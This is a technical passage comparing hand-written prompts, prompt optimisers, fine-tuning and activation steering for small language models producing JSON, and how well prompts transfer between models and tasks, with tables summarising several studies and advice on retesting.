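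The hand-written prompt, printed in full in the appendix, also contained no worked example. It told the model that it was a maths expert, asked for a step-by-step solution and a final number, and named the two JSON keys. The scores of 44.4%, 0% and 74.3% are therefore zero-shot results and can't show that an optimiser beats a prompt with examples. One example of a bare JSON object might have removed many of Gemma's fences, much as Verma's two examples halved them for Claude Haiku 4.5. A fair test would add three worked examples and the fence-stripping code to the hand-written prompt, and let its author revise it after seeing some failures.

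### Constrained decoding in the same test

Constrained decoding did badly here, which seems to contradict the results of Chavan and of Nguyen and colleagues. Qwen's output accuracy with it was 32.8%, less than half its score with the hand-written prompt alone. Constrained decoding also took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long per reply as the model with no system prompt, while the optimised prompts took 0.71 to 1.06 times as long on GSM8K.

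The prompts explain at least part of the contradiction. Galeone and colleagues tested two constrained conditions, one with no system prompt and one with the hand-written prompt minus its format instructions. The model wasn't told to produce JSON in either condition, so the decoder had to force an opening brace where the model would otherwise have started a sentence. Nguyen and colleagues used the same prompt with and without constraints, and found no such loss.

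More than half of Gemma's constrained outputs (52.4%) were exact duplicates, although the questions were all different. That looks more like a fault in this set-up than a general drawback of enforcing a format. The study also has no condition that combines a full prompt with an enforced schema, as the shop would. The slowdown is a better reason for caution because it applies to every message, but it depends on the serving software, and the shop can measure it in an afternoon.

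### Optimisers that choose examples

A different study did let software choose worked examples, and its results are much more mixed. In *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing*, Šléher, Brach and colleagues (2026) asked models to sort queries into law, finance or healthcare, or to reject them as unsafe or off-topic. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on queries the model should accept and accuracy on queries it should reject, so a model can't score well by rejecting everything.

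The study compared a plain hand-written prompt with three versions built in DSPy, a framework for writing and optimising prompts. The first version used DSPy's own layout and no examples. The second added up to six examples, which DSPy picked by trying several sets on 30 labelled queries. The third used GEPA, an optimiser that started from the second version and rewrote it using GPT-5.4 and 130 labelled queries.

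| Model | Plain prompt | DSPy, no examples | DSPy, chosen examples | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 94.6 | 93.6 | 95.7 | 95.6 |
| Granite 4 Tiny 7B | 54.3 | 83.1 | 78.7 | 81.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 81.8 | 78.0 | 90.9 | 82.9 |
| Gemma 4 E2B 5B | 93.8 | 89.7 | 94.2 | 89.9 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 93.0 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 91.7 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 90.6 | 80.6 | 70.4 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 60.4 | 20.2 | 67.8 | 48.9 |

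Chosen examples were best for four of the seven models and the plain prompt for two. GEPA, the most elaborate method, was not best for any. Averaged over the models, chosen examples scored 84.3, GEPA 81.7 and the plain prompt 81.2. These are single runs, so differences of a point or so may be noise.

The models that gained most were failing in an obvious way. With the plain prompt, Granite accepted and correctly sorted only 37% of the valid queries. Chosen examples raised that to 95%, but the share of invalid queries it rejected fell from almost 100% to 67%. Qwen3.5 2B didn't have Granite's problem, and the examples did it more harm than good, cutting its rejection rate from 91% to 56%. The shop faces a similar trade-off between missing real hazards and reporting ones that don't exist, and an optimiser will balance the two according to the score it is given.

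The shop should therefore give recall for `safety_concern` its own weight in that score. The labelled messages, like the test set, would also need to include far more hazards than an ordinary sample does.

### Training on labelled messages

Fine-tuning can teach conventions that would take pages to write down. Developers of small models mostly use LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. QLoRA does the same with the original weights compressed to 4 bits each, so training can fit on an ordinary graphics card.

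In *Performance Trade-offs of Optimizing Small Language Models for E-Commerce*, Licardo and Tanković (2025) tested models on a task very like the shop's. Each model read a customer's request in English, Croatian or Spanish and returned JSON containing an action, a product and a quantity. An answer counted as correct only if all three were right. QLoRA training on about 2,700 synthetic examples raised Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy on 100 test messages from 82% to 99%, and Gemma 3 1B's from 78% to 90%.

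The test suited fine-tuning because the test messages had the same structure as the synthetic training messages. Real customers' messages would be less predictable. Licardo and Tanković also describe worked examples only in the prompts for OpenAI's models, so the untuned small models may have had none. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 96% without fine-tuning, getting three fewer messages right than the fine-tuned Llama. A slightly larger model can sometimes replace fine-tuning, though it costs more per message.

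Compressing a model after training can undo the gain. The trained Llama still scored 99% in one 4-bit format but fell to 89% in another and 60% in a 3-bit format, so the shop should run its tests on the exact file it plans to deploy.

A much larger study covers models from 360 million to 3 billion parameters. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) used QLoRA to train five models to name the relation between two marked words or names in a sentence, such as a person and the school they attended. The best model under a billion parameters, Qwen2.5-0.5B, averaged an F1 score of 0.83 over seven sets of general text. On the same sets, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.69 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.66.

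Christou and Tsoumakas acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. The large models had a list of the allowed labels but no examples, while the small ones had trained on up to 200,000 examples. The main results include no untuned small model, so they don't show how much training improved any of the small models. The models also output a single label rather than a JSON object. The study does show that a very small model can do well when trained on enough labelled examples. RoBERTa-base, an older classifier with 125 million parameters, also reached 0.83 after training. A shop with enough labelled messages could use a classifier of that size for `category` and `urgency` instead of generating text for those fields.

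Worked examples still mattered after training. Christou and Tsoumakas trained each model with and without two examples in its prompts, then varied the prompt at test time. The table leaves out two training set-ups that failed.

| Examples in training prompts | Examples in test prompts | Models under 1 billion | 3-billion models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.647 | 0.817 |
| Two | Two | 0.778 | 0.823 |
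| Two | None | 0.373 | 0.679 |

Two worked examples raised the smallest models' scores by 13 points but hardly helped the larger ones. A model trained with examples did much worse without them, so a developer who fine-tunes with a particular prompt should keep using it after training.

The two failures were problems of format. SmolLM3-3B wrote its reasoning where the label should have been and scored zero, and Qwen2.5-3B answered with labels from the wrong dataset. Neither problem occurred in the versions trained and tested with two examples. Listing the allowed labels in the prompt, however, lowered the trained models' scores by 3.2 points on average. Untuned models often need such a list, but training on thousands of correct labels evidently makes it unnecessary.

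### Steering the activations

Activation steering changes neither the prompt nor the weights. While the model runs, the software adds a fixed vector to the activations at one layer:

h′ = h + αw

Here h is the original activation, w is a direction associated with some concept and α sets the strength. The simplest way to find w is to average the activations over texts that express the concept and subtract the average over texts that don't.

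The main comparison with prompting is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which tested ways to make two Gemma-2 models work each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated requests. Another language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. The trained methods had 144 examples per concept, half of them without the concept. The table averages results from the two layers tested in each model.

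| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| Fine-tuning with LoReFT, the best training method | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1, the best steering method | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of averages | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 |

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, some of which match recognisable concepts. Prompting tied with the best form of training on the 2-billion-parameter model and did much better than every other method on the 9-billion one. GPT-4o-mini wrote the prompts, so this is evidence for prompting in general, not for hand-written prompts. The prompts averaged 93 tokens in the version that *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) used.

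Later work has narrowed the gap. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) nearly tripled the sparse autoencoder's score on the 9-billion-parameter model by choosing features according to their effect on the output. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used better-chosen and better-labelled features to bring the score close to LoRA's, though still behind prompting.

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) designed a steering method that imitates what a prompt does. They found that a prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas ordinary steering applies the same strength at every token. Their method learns a separate strength for each token, and its best versions compare favourably with prompting on AxBench. But it learns from answers that the model wrote with a steering prompt, so the developer needs a working prompt before training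 can begin.

These results provide little evidence about JSON output. According to *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), none of AxBench's 500 concepts is a form of output. Steering with a single direction might make a model mention safety more often, but nothing in these results suggests that it could make the model write four exact field names and put a null in the right place. This kind of steering also needs access to the model's activations, which most hosted services don't offer.

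Differences between the tasks can explain why prompting beat training in AxBench but not in the fine-tuning results. An instruction like "mention the Golden Gate Bridge" is easy to write, and 72 positive examples add little to it. The boundaries between dozens of relations are much harder to put into words, and thousands of labels convey them better. The shop's field names and null rules are easy to state in a prompt, but its habits in deciding what counts as urgent may be harder to describe and easier to convey with labels.

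### When each method pays

The choice depends first on how many labelled messages the shop has. With fewer than about 30, it has little to optimise or train on and should write the examples itself, keeping some messages back for testing. With roughly 30 to 250, it can run one of the kinds of optimiser described above. Fine-tuning starts to look realistic at a few hundred. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B trained on 500 labelled pairs of texts rated fear about immigration almost as well as a 72-billion-parameter model with five worked examples. *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) reports gains of more than 30 points from training on five examples instead of putting them in the prompt, but five messages are unlikely to teach the shop's model every category, null and hazard.

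| Method | Labelled messages | One-off cost | Cost on each call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt with examples | A handful, plus a test set | Some hours of writing and testing | About 300 tokens for six short examples |
| Optimised prompt | 30 to 250, plus a test set | Up to about 1,000 calls to the small model per run, and a few to a strong one | The length of the final prompt |
| Fine-tuning | 500 to several thousand, plus a test set | Labelling and training | Little or nothing extra |
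| Activation steering | About 144 per concept in AxBench | Finding the direction and strength | Little extra, but needs access to activations |

Labelling usually takes longer than computing. At 30 seconds a message, 250 labels take about two hours and 2,700 take more than 22 hours. Christou and Tsoumakas needed roughly 16 hours on one desktop graphics card to train a model with under a billion parameters, mostly because they used so many examples. At the same speed, five passes over 2,700 examples would take about half an hour.

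The money saved by removing examples from the prompt rarely covers the cost of training. If labelling and training cost $500, input tokens cost $0.10 per million, and the trained model needs 300 fewer tokens per message, the shop would have to process nearly 17 million messages to break even. Using a smaller model saves far more. Christou and Tsoumakas estimate that one extraction on an ordinary processor takes 180 milliseconds with their 0.5-billion-parameter model and 850 to 900 milliseconds with their 3-billion-parameter models. Their best models of the two sizes scored 0.83 and 0.84 on general text. Training is worthwhile when it lets a much smaller model do the job, or when careful prompting has stopped improving a score that matters.

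Hand-written prompts are better suited to tasks that keep changing. When the shop adds a field to its schema, it can correct six examples in a few minutes and rerun its tests. An optimised prompt needs corrected labels and another optimisation run, and may need a further run for a new model. A fine-tuned model needs the new field in every training output. If the shop forgot to add `safety_concern`, the field would be missing from 2,700 old outputs instead of three examples, and changing the prompt afterwards might not be enough to make the model include it.

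## Whether a prompt transfers to other models and tasks

New small models appear every few months, so a shop that has spent a week on its prompt will probably want to run it on a different model within a year. It may also want to reuse the prompt for another job, such as screening product reviews. Most research on prompt transfer has tested prompts that an optimiser wrote, so it applies only indirectly to hand-written prompts.

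### Gain and shortfall

Two quantities describe how well a borrowed prompt works on a new model, the target:

gain = score with the borrowed prompt − score with a baseline prompt

shortfall = score with the target's own best prompt − score with the borrowed prompt

Suppose the shop's new model has an output accuracy of 80% with a bare description of the task, 86% with the old model's prompt and 90% with a prompt tuned for the new model. The old prompt's gain over the bare description is 6 points, and its shortfall from the tuned prompt is 4. The gain and shortfall always add up to the tuned prompt's improvement over the bare description, here 10 points.

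If the gain is negative, the shop would do better with the bare description. A negative shortfall means the borrowed prompt beats the target model's "own best" prompt, which can happen because that prompt is only the best one anyone has found for that model.

### Five models exchange prompts

In *PMPO*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) optimised a prompt for each of five open models and then tested every prompt on every model. In their method, a model rewrites its own prompt, and the software keeps the version that makes the right answers most probable. The task, Navigate, lists steps and turns and asks whether following them leads back to the start. The table shows accuracy, with each model's score with its own prompt in bold.

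| Target model | Prompt from Qwen2.5-0.5B | From DeepSeek-1.5B | From Llama-3.1-8B | From Qwen2.5-14B | From Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | **58.0%** | 56.8% | 46.4% | 50.0% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek-1.5B | 61.2% | **77.2%** | 70.0% | 64.0% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.8% | 79.2% | **80.0%** | 85.2% | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 94.8% | 89.6% | **96.0%** | 95.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 97.2% | 94.8% | 95.2% | 97.2% | **98.0%** |

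These figures show the shortfall from borrowing a prompt but not any gain over an unoptimised prompt, because there is no score for one. DeepSeek-1.5B lost the most, with an average shortfall of 13.8 points across all four borrowed prompts and 18.8 points with the largest model's prompt. The average shortfall was 3.2 points for Qwen2.5-14B and 1.9 for Qwen2.5-32B. Qwen2.5-0.5B's results are hard to interpret because it never scored above 58% on a yes-or-no question.

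Zhao and colleagues suggest that small models have trouble with the long or complex instructions that large models produce. They also write that prompts consistently work best on the model they came from, but Llama-3.1-8B is an exception. It scored 80.0% with its own prompt, 85.2% with Qwen2.5-14B's and 86.0% with Qwen2.5-32B's. All the scores are multiples of 0.4%, which implies a test of 250 questions. The 6-point difference would then be 15 questions and could partly be luck. Each model wrote its own prompt, so the two Qwen models, which are larger, may also have written better ones.

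The gain from using another model's prompt can be roughly estimated for one target, Qwen2.5-14B, which scored 89.6% on Navigate with Llama-3.1-8B's prompt. In a separate test with one worked example, Qwen2.5-14B scored 66.0% with a prompt that asked only for the answer and 90.8% with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The estimated gain therefore depends on the baseline, since Llama-3.1-8B's prompt did 23.6 points better than the first and 1.2 points worse than the second.

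### Chess puzzles

Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, measured gains directly. Each model received a chess position as text and a list of the legal moves, and most had to return the best move in JSON. The baseline prompt was a single sentence. The researchers ran six optimisers on eight models. For seven of the models, they picked the best prompt and tried it on all the others. They tested the eighth, GPT-5.6 Luna, only with the other models' prompts, because its own selected prompt was the unchanged baseline.

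Of the 49 pairings of a prompt with another model, 31 raised that model's accuracy on 559 test puzzles, 16 lowered it and 2 left it unchanged. The prompt for Jev 1.13 raised accuracy in all seven other models, by 0.18 to 3.10 percentage points. Without that prompt, 24 of the remaining 42 pairings raised accuracy and 16 lowered it.

DeepSeek V4 Pro gained the most from Jev's prompt, which raised its accuracy by 3.1 points, from 14.5% with the baseline to 17.6%. Its accuracy with its own best optimiser was 16.3%, 1.3 points lower than with Jev's prompt. The 16.3% is an average of three optimisation runs, whereas Jev's prompt was the best of many, but the three runs varied so little that none can have scored above 16.7%.

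Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite improved the most with prompts optimised for it, by 7.6 points on average with its best optimiser, but its prompt lowered the accuracy of five of the other seven models. Examples made up about 78% of the length of that optimiser's prompts for Flash Lite. Jev is a classifier that picks a move from the list, so it can't make formatting mistakes for a prompt to prevent. Its prompt may have transferred well because all of the prompt's benefit came from advice about chess. This is a guess based on one prompt, and none of the eight models is known to be small.

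### Eleven models and one reading task

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) found less benefit from using prompts optimised for other models. They ran the optimiser GEPA separately for eleven models, five of which had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and tried each resulting system prompt on the other ten. The task was to decide whether a text supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. Across the 110 pairings, scores fell by an average of 1.4 points, and most individual changes were negative or close to zero.

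With a borrowed prompt, a model gave the same answer as with its baseline prompt on an average of 90.4% of the 400 questions. In a typical pairing, about 38 answers changed, for a net loss of about 6 correct ones. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, chance alone would typically produce a net difference of about 6 (the square root of 38). We can't tell from a single pairing like this whether a prompt transfers, although the average over all pairings is more reliable.

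In the same study, Chlenski and colleagues gave ten alternative system prompts to all eleven models and measured how each prompt shifted a model's preference between answers on each question. The shifts in one model accounted for only about 9% of the variation in another's. The same change in wording evidently pushes different models towards different answers, which helps explain the weak transfer.

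The chess prompts may have transferred better partly because the researchers picked each one from many optimisation runs. The GEPA runs in *Surrogate Fidelity* were short, with 20 steps on batches of 20 questions, and a prompt that barely improves results on the model it was optimised for has little benefit to transfer to other models.

### From a 9-billion to a 12-billion model

The test closest to the shop's situation moved prompts between two small models. *APO-DD* (Takada, Okatsu and colleagues, 2026) had models sort chat-room messages into separate conversations when several were running at once. It optimised the prompt's instructions and its layout of the chat messages for Qwen3.5-9B, then used both unchanged on Gemma-4-12B. The table shows scores when the model had to pick the earlier message that each new message answers. Each score is an average of seven measures of how well the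 model's groups match the correct ones.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal starting prompt | 57.7 | 65.3 |
| Optimised layout | 61.3 | 48.9 |
| Optimised layout and instructions | 54.8 | 69.5 |

The optimised layout gained 3.6 points on Qwen but lost 16.4 on Gemma. Optimising both parts lost 2.9 points on Qwen but gained 4.2 on Gemma.

The twelve set-ups combined three choices of what to optimise with four ways of asking the question. Overall, a set-up's rank by score on Qwen did not predict its rank on Gemma (the rank correlation was zero). The best set-up on Gemma, which scored 76.1, was only eighth on Qwen. But the best on Qwen came second on Gemma, so choosing the winner would have worked well in this case. Takada and colleagues optimised each set-up only once, and another run might have produced a different order.

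Optimised instructions transferred better than optimised layouts. On Gemma, the instructions beat the starting prompt in all three set-ups where the optimiser had changed them, while the layouts usually did worse than the starting prompt. This may be because instructions mostly describe the task, which is the same for every model, whereas the best layout depends on how a particular model processes its input.

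### Making a prompt more general

*No Loss, No Gain* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces GRACE, an optimiser designed to keep prompts from becoming too specific. It revises a prompt using both right and wrong answers and rejects any revision that doesn't improve the score on validation questions. After five rejections in a row, it compresses the prompt by merging overlapping rules and replacing instructions for particular cases with broader ones.

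Shi and colleagues optimised prompts on DeepSeek-V3, a very large model, and report that GRACE's prompts transferred to other models better than those from competing optimisers. Compression may be part of the reason, if it removes rules written for a handful of training questions, which are unlikely to help a different model. But a prompt can beat other transferred prompts and still do worse than the best prompt for the target model.

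### Shortened examples

Worked examples contain a lot of text that a given model may not need. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) measured how much they could delete. They started with a hand-written prompt of 1,749 characters, whose two examples each turned a request for a Python function into a numbered list of requirements and a logical formula. The method comes from software testing, where programmers use it to find the smallest input that still triggers a bug:

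1. Delete a piece of the example.
2. Run the model on two test requests.
3. Keep the deletion if both outputs match those from the full example, and match again on a second run. Otherwise, put the piece back.
4. Repeat with smaller pieces until every further deletion changes an output.

Across six models and two randomness settings, the method removed an average of 65.3% of the characters. It removed 48% to 55% for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, and 84% to 87% for Llama-3.3-70B. It was more likely to remove notes about how the two examples related to each other than labels such as "P1" and "C1" or the requirement text.

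Alfageeh and colleagues then tried each shortened version on the other five models. The table gives results for four of the six versions, with randomness turned off.

| Model for which the example was shortened | Length in tokens | Other models with usable output | Average accuracy on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 153 | 5 of 5 | 88.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90 | 5 of 5 | 96.7% |
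| Qwen-2.5-32B | 63 | 0 of 5 | None |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 29 | 4 of 5 | Below 50% |

The version for Qwen-2.5-32B worked every time on that model but did not work on any other. Adding some randomness made the method stop earlier, leaving about 97 tokens for the same model. That version worked on all five other models, with an average accuracy of 93.4%. The amount of text left seems to have mattered more than which model the example came from, and the shorter version may have lacked text that the other models required.

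Here too, a model sometimes did better with another model's shortened version than with its own. Qwen-2.5-72B was right 90.8% of the time with its own and 100% of the time with those from Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B.

The study used one prompt, and it used the same two requests to choose the deletions and measure the results, so a shortened version might fail on a third request. The result is still a reason not to trim examples to the minimum that works for one model. The shop's examples are already short, and removing the repeated `"safety_concern": null` might have no effect on the current model but cause the model that replaces it to omit the field.

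### Hand-written prompts

The full example in that study was hand-written, and all six models could start from it, but this shows only that it worked on two requests. Results on the GSM8K maths problems are less encouraging, as Galeone and colleagues' hand-written prompt worked at least partly on two small models but scored zero on a third because of code fences.

Takada and colleagues also tested a hand-refined prompt. Two of them had earlier found that refining prompts by hand let Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, clearly outperform conventional methods at separating conversations. On Qwen3.5-9B, their adapted version of the prompt scored 57.5 at best, no better than the 57.7 of the minimal starting prompt. They had removed a request for reasons to save time, which may have lowered the score.

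Whether the hand-refined prompt helped also depended on how the researchers set up the task. On a second collection of chats, it scored 4.7 points below the minimal prompt when the model had to pick an earlier message, but 18.5 points above it when the model had to pick a whole conversation and could also see later messages.

Whether a hand-written prompt transfers probably depends on why each line is there. Some lines define the task, such as "write null if the customer reports no hazard", and apply to any model. Others correct one model's habits. A warning against code fences, for example, helps only a model that writes them. These corrections tend to accumulate as the author fixes failures. If the author records the failure behind each one, they can test whether the next model still needs it.

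Newer models may need less of the prompt, as Anthropic found with its coding agent. But those models were large, and *PMPO* suggests more caution when moving a prompt to a smaller one.

### Changes to a hosted model

An online service may also replace a model's weights, or the software that runs them, without changing the model's name. A model file on the shop's own computer stays the same until somebody replaces it.

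About two months after their original run, Chlenski and colleagues reran their models five times on 3,270 yes-or-no questions. The five open models, which they could run from fixed weights, reproduced the original results exactly. The hosted models varied even between repeat runs, mostly in the two GPT models' responses to deleted sentences. When a hosted model's answers differ from those of two months earlier, the cause may be an update, ordinary variation or both.

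To tell these apart, the shop can run its test set twice on the same day and count how many answers differ. If a later run differs from the first by much more than that, the service has probably changed.

### From one task to another

A prompt can fail to transfer to another task even when the model stays the same. Lesort and colleagues tested whether prompts optimised on chess puzzles also helped models play better. Three models played up to ten moves from each of ten starting positions against Stockfish, a strong chess program, and repeated the set three times. The researchers measured how much worse each move was than Stockfish's best move, in hundredths of a pawn.

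| Model | Puzzle accuracy, baseline and optimised | Average loss per move, baseline and optimised |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3% and 33.9% | 56 and 53 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5% and 16.3% | 4,608 and 4,517 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5% and 10.4% | 7,094 and 7,030 |

All three averages improved slightly, but none of the changes was statistically significant. A few disastrous moves dominate the averages for the two weaker models, so a real improvement would have been hard to detect in 30 short games. Their median losses did fall, from 47 to 33 for DeepSeek and from 71 to 48 for Qwen. Advice about looking for a winning move may be less useful in games than in puzzles, because every puzzle has one and most game positions do not.

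Moving to a closely related task can also reduce a prompt's advantage. The best optimised set-up in *APO-DD* was developed on technical chats about the Ubuntu operating system. On test chats from the same source, it beat the best hand-refined set-up by 11.2 points. Its lead fell to 5.1 points on chats about other topics and 1.2 points on technical chats from Slack, a different platform. It did transfer, since it was still the best set-up on each collection. But the layout that had gained 3.6 points when the model had to pick an earlier message in Ubuntu chats lost 6.2 points on the other topics.

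Changing the output format can affect how well a prompt works as much as changing the subject can. Usman's instruction not to infer missing reactions greatly reduced fabrication in prose, but it made no difference for most models when the schema required an answer.

The shop faces a similar problem when it moves from its test set to real messages. Half of the messages in its hazard test report a hazard, compared with about 5% of ordinary messages. Suppose the screener catches 95% of hazards and wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages.

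| | 200 test messages | 2,000 ordinary messages |
|---|---|---|
| Real hazards | 100 | 100 |
| Hazards caught | 95 | 95 |
| Hazards invented | 2 | 38 |
| Share of warnings that are real | 98% | 71% |

The model and prompt behave the same way in both columns. The safety team gets many more false alarms because harmless messages are much more common in practice than in the balanced test. When the shop compares prompts on that test, it should convert the results to match the mix of messages it receives.

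### What to test again

Every change of model or task calls for some testing, but not always the same tests.

| Change | What to run |
|---|---|
| New model, family or size | The bare task description, the current prompt and the best few alternative sets of examples, all on the full test set |
| New compression of the same model | The current prompt on the full test set |
| New chat template or serving software | JSON validity, and a person's check of about 20 complete outputs |
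| Hosted model, every month or after an announced update | The current prompt on the full test set, compared with the saved answers |
| New or renamed field | Recall and fabrication for every field, with new messages that supply the changed one |
| New products, language or source of messages | A fresh sample of labelled messages, including new kinds of hazard |

The bare description is the baseline for measuring the gain on a new model. Without it, the shop can't tell whether its examples still help, and with some models they may not. The shortfall takes more work to measure because somebody has to look for a better prompt. Trying the alternative example sets gives a quick first estimate. If one of them clearly beats the current prompt, the shortfall is at least the difference between their scores, and a longer search may be worthwhile.

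Comparing answers message by message is more informative than comparing two percentages. Suppose the new model misses 10 hazards that the old one caught and catches 1 that the old one missed. Eleven answers have changed, and chance would typically produce a net difference of about 3 (the square root of 11), so a net loss of 9 is very likely a real decline. If the new model instead missed 6 and caught 4, the net loss of 2 could easily be luck. The shop should still read the 6 missed messages, since they may share a feature, such as a type of hazard that none of its examples shows.
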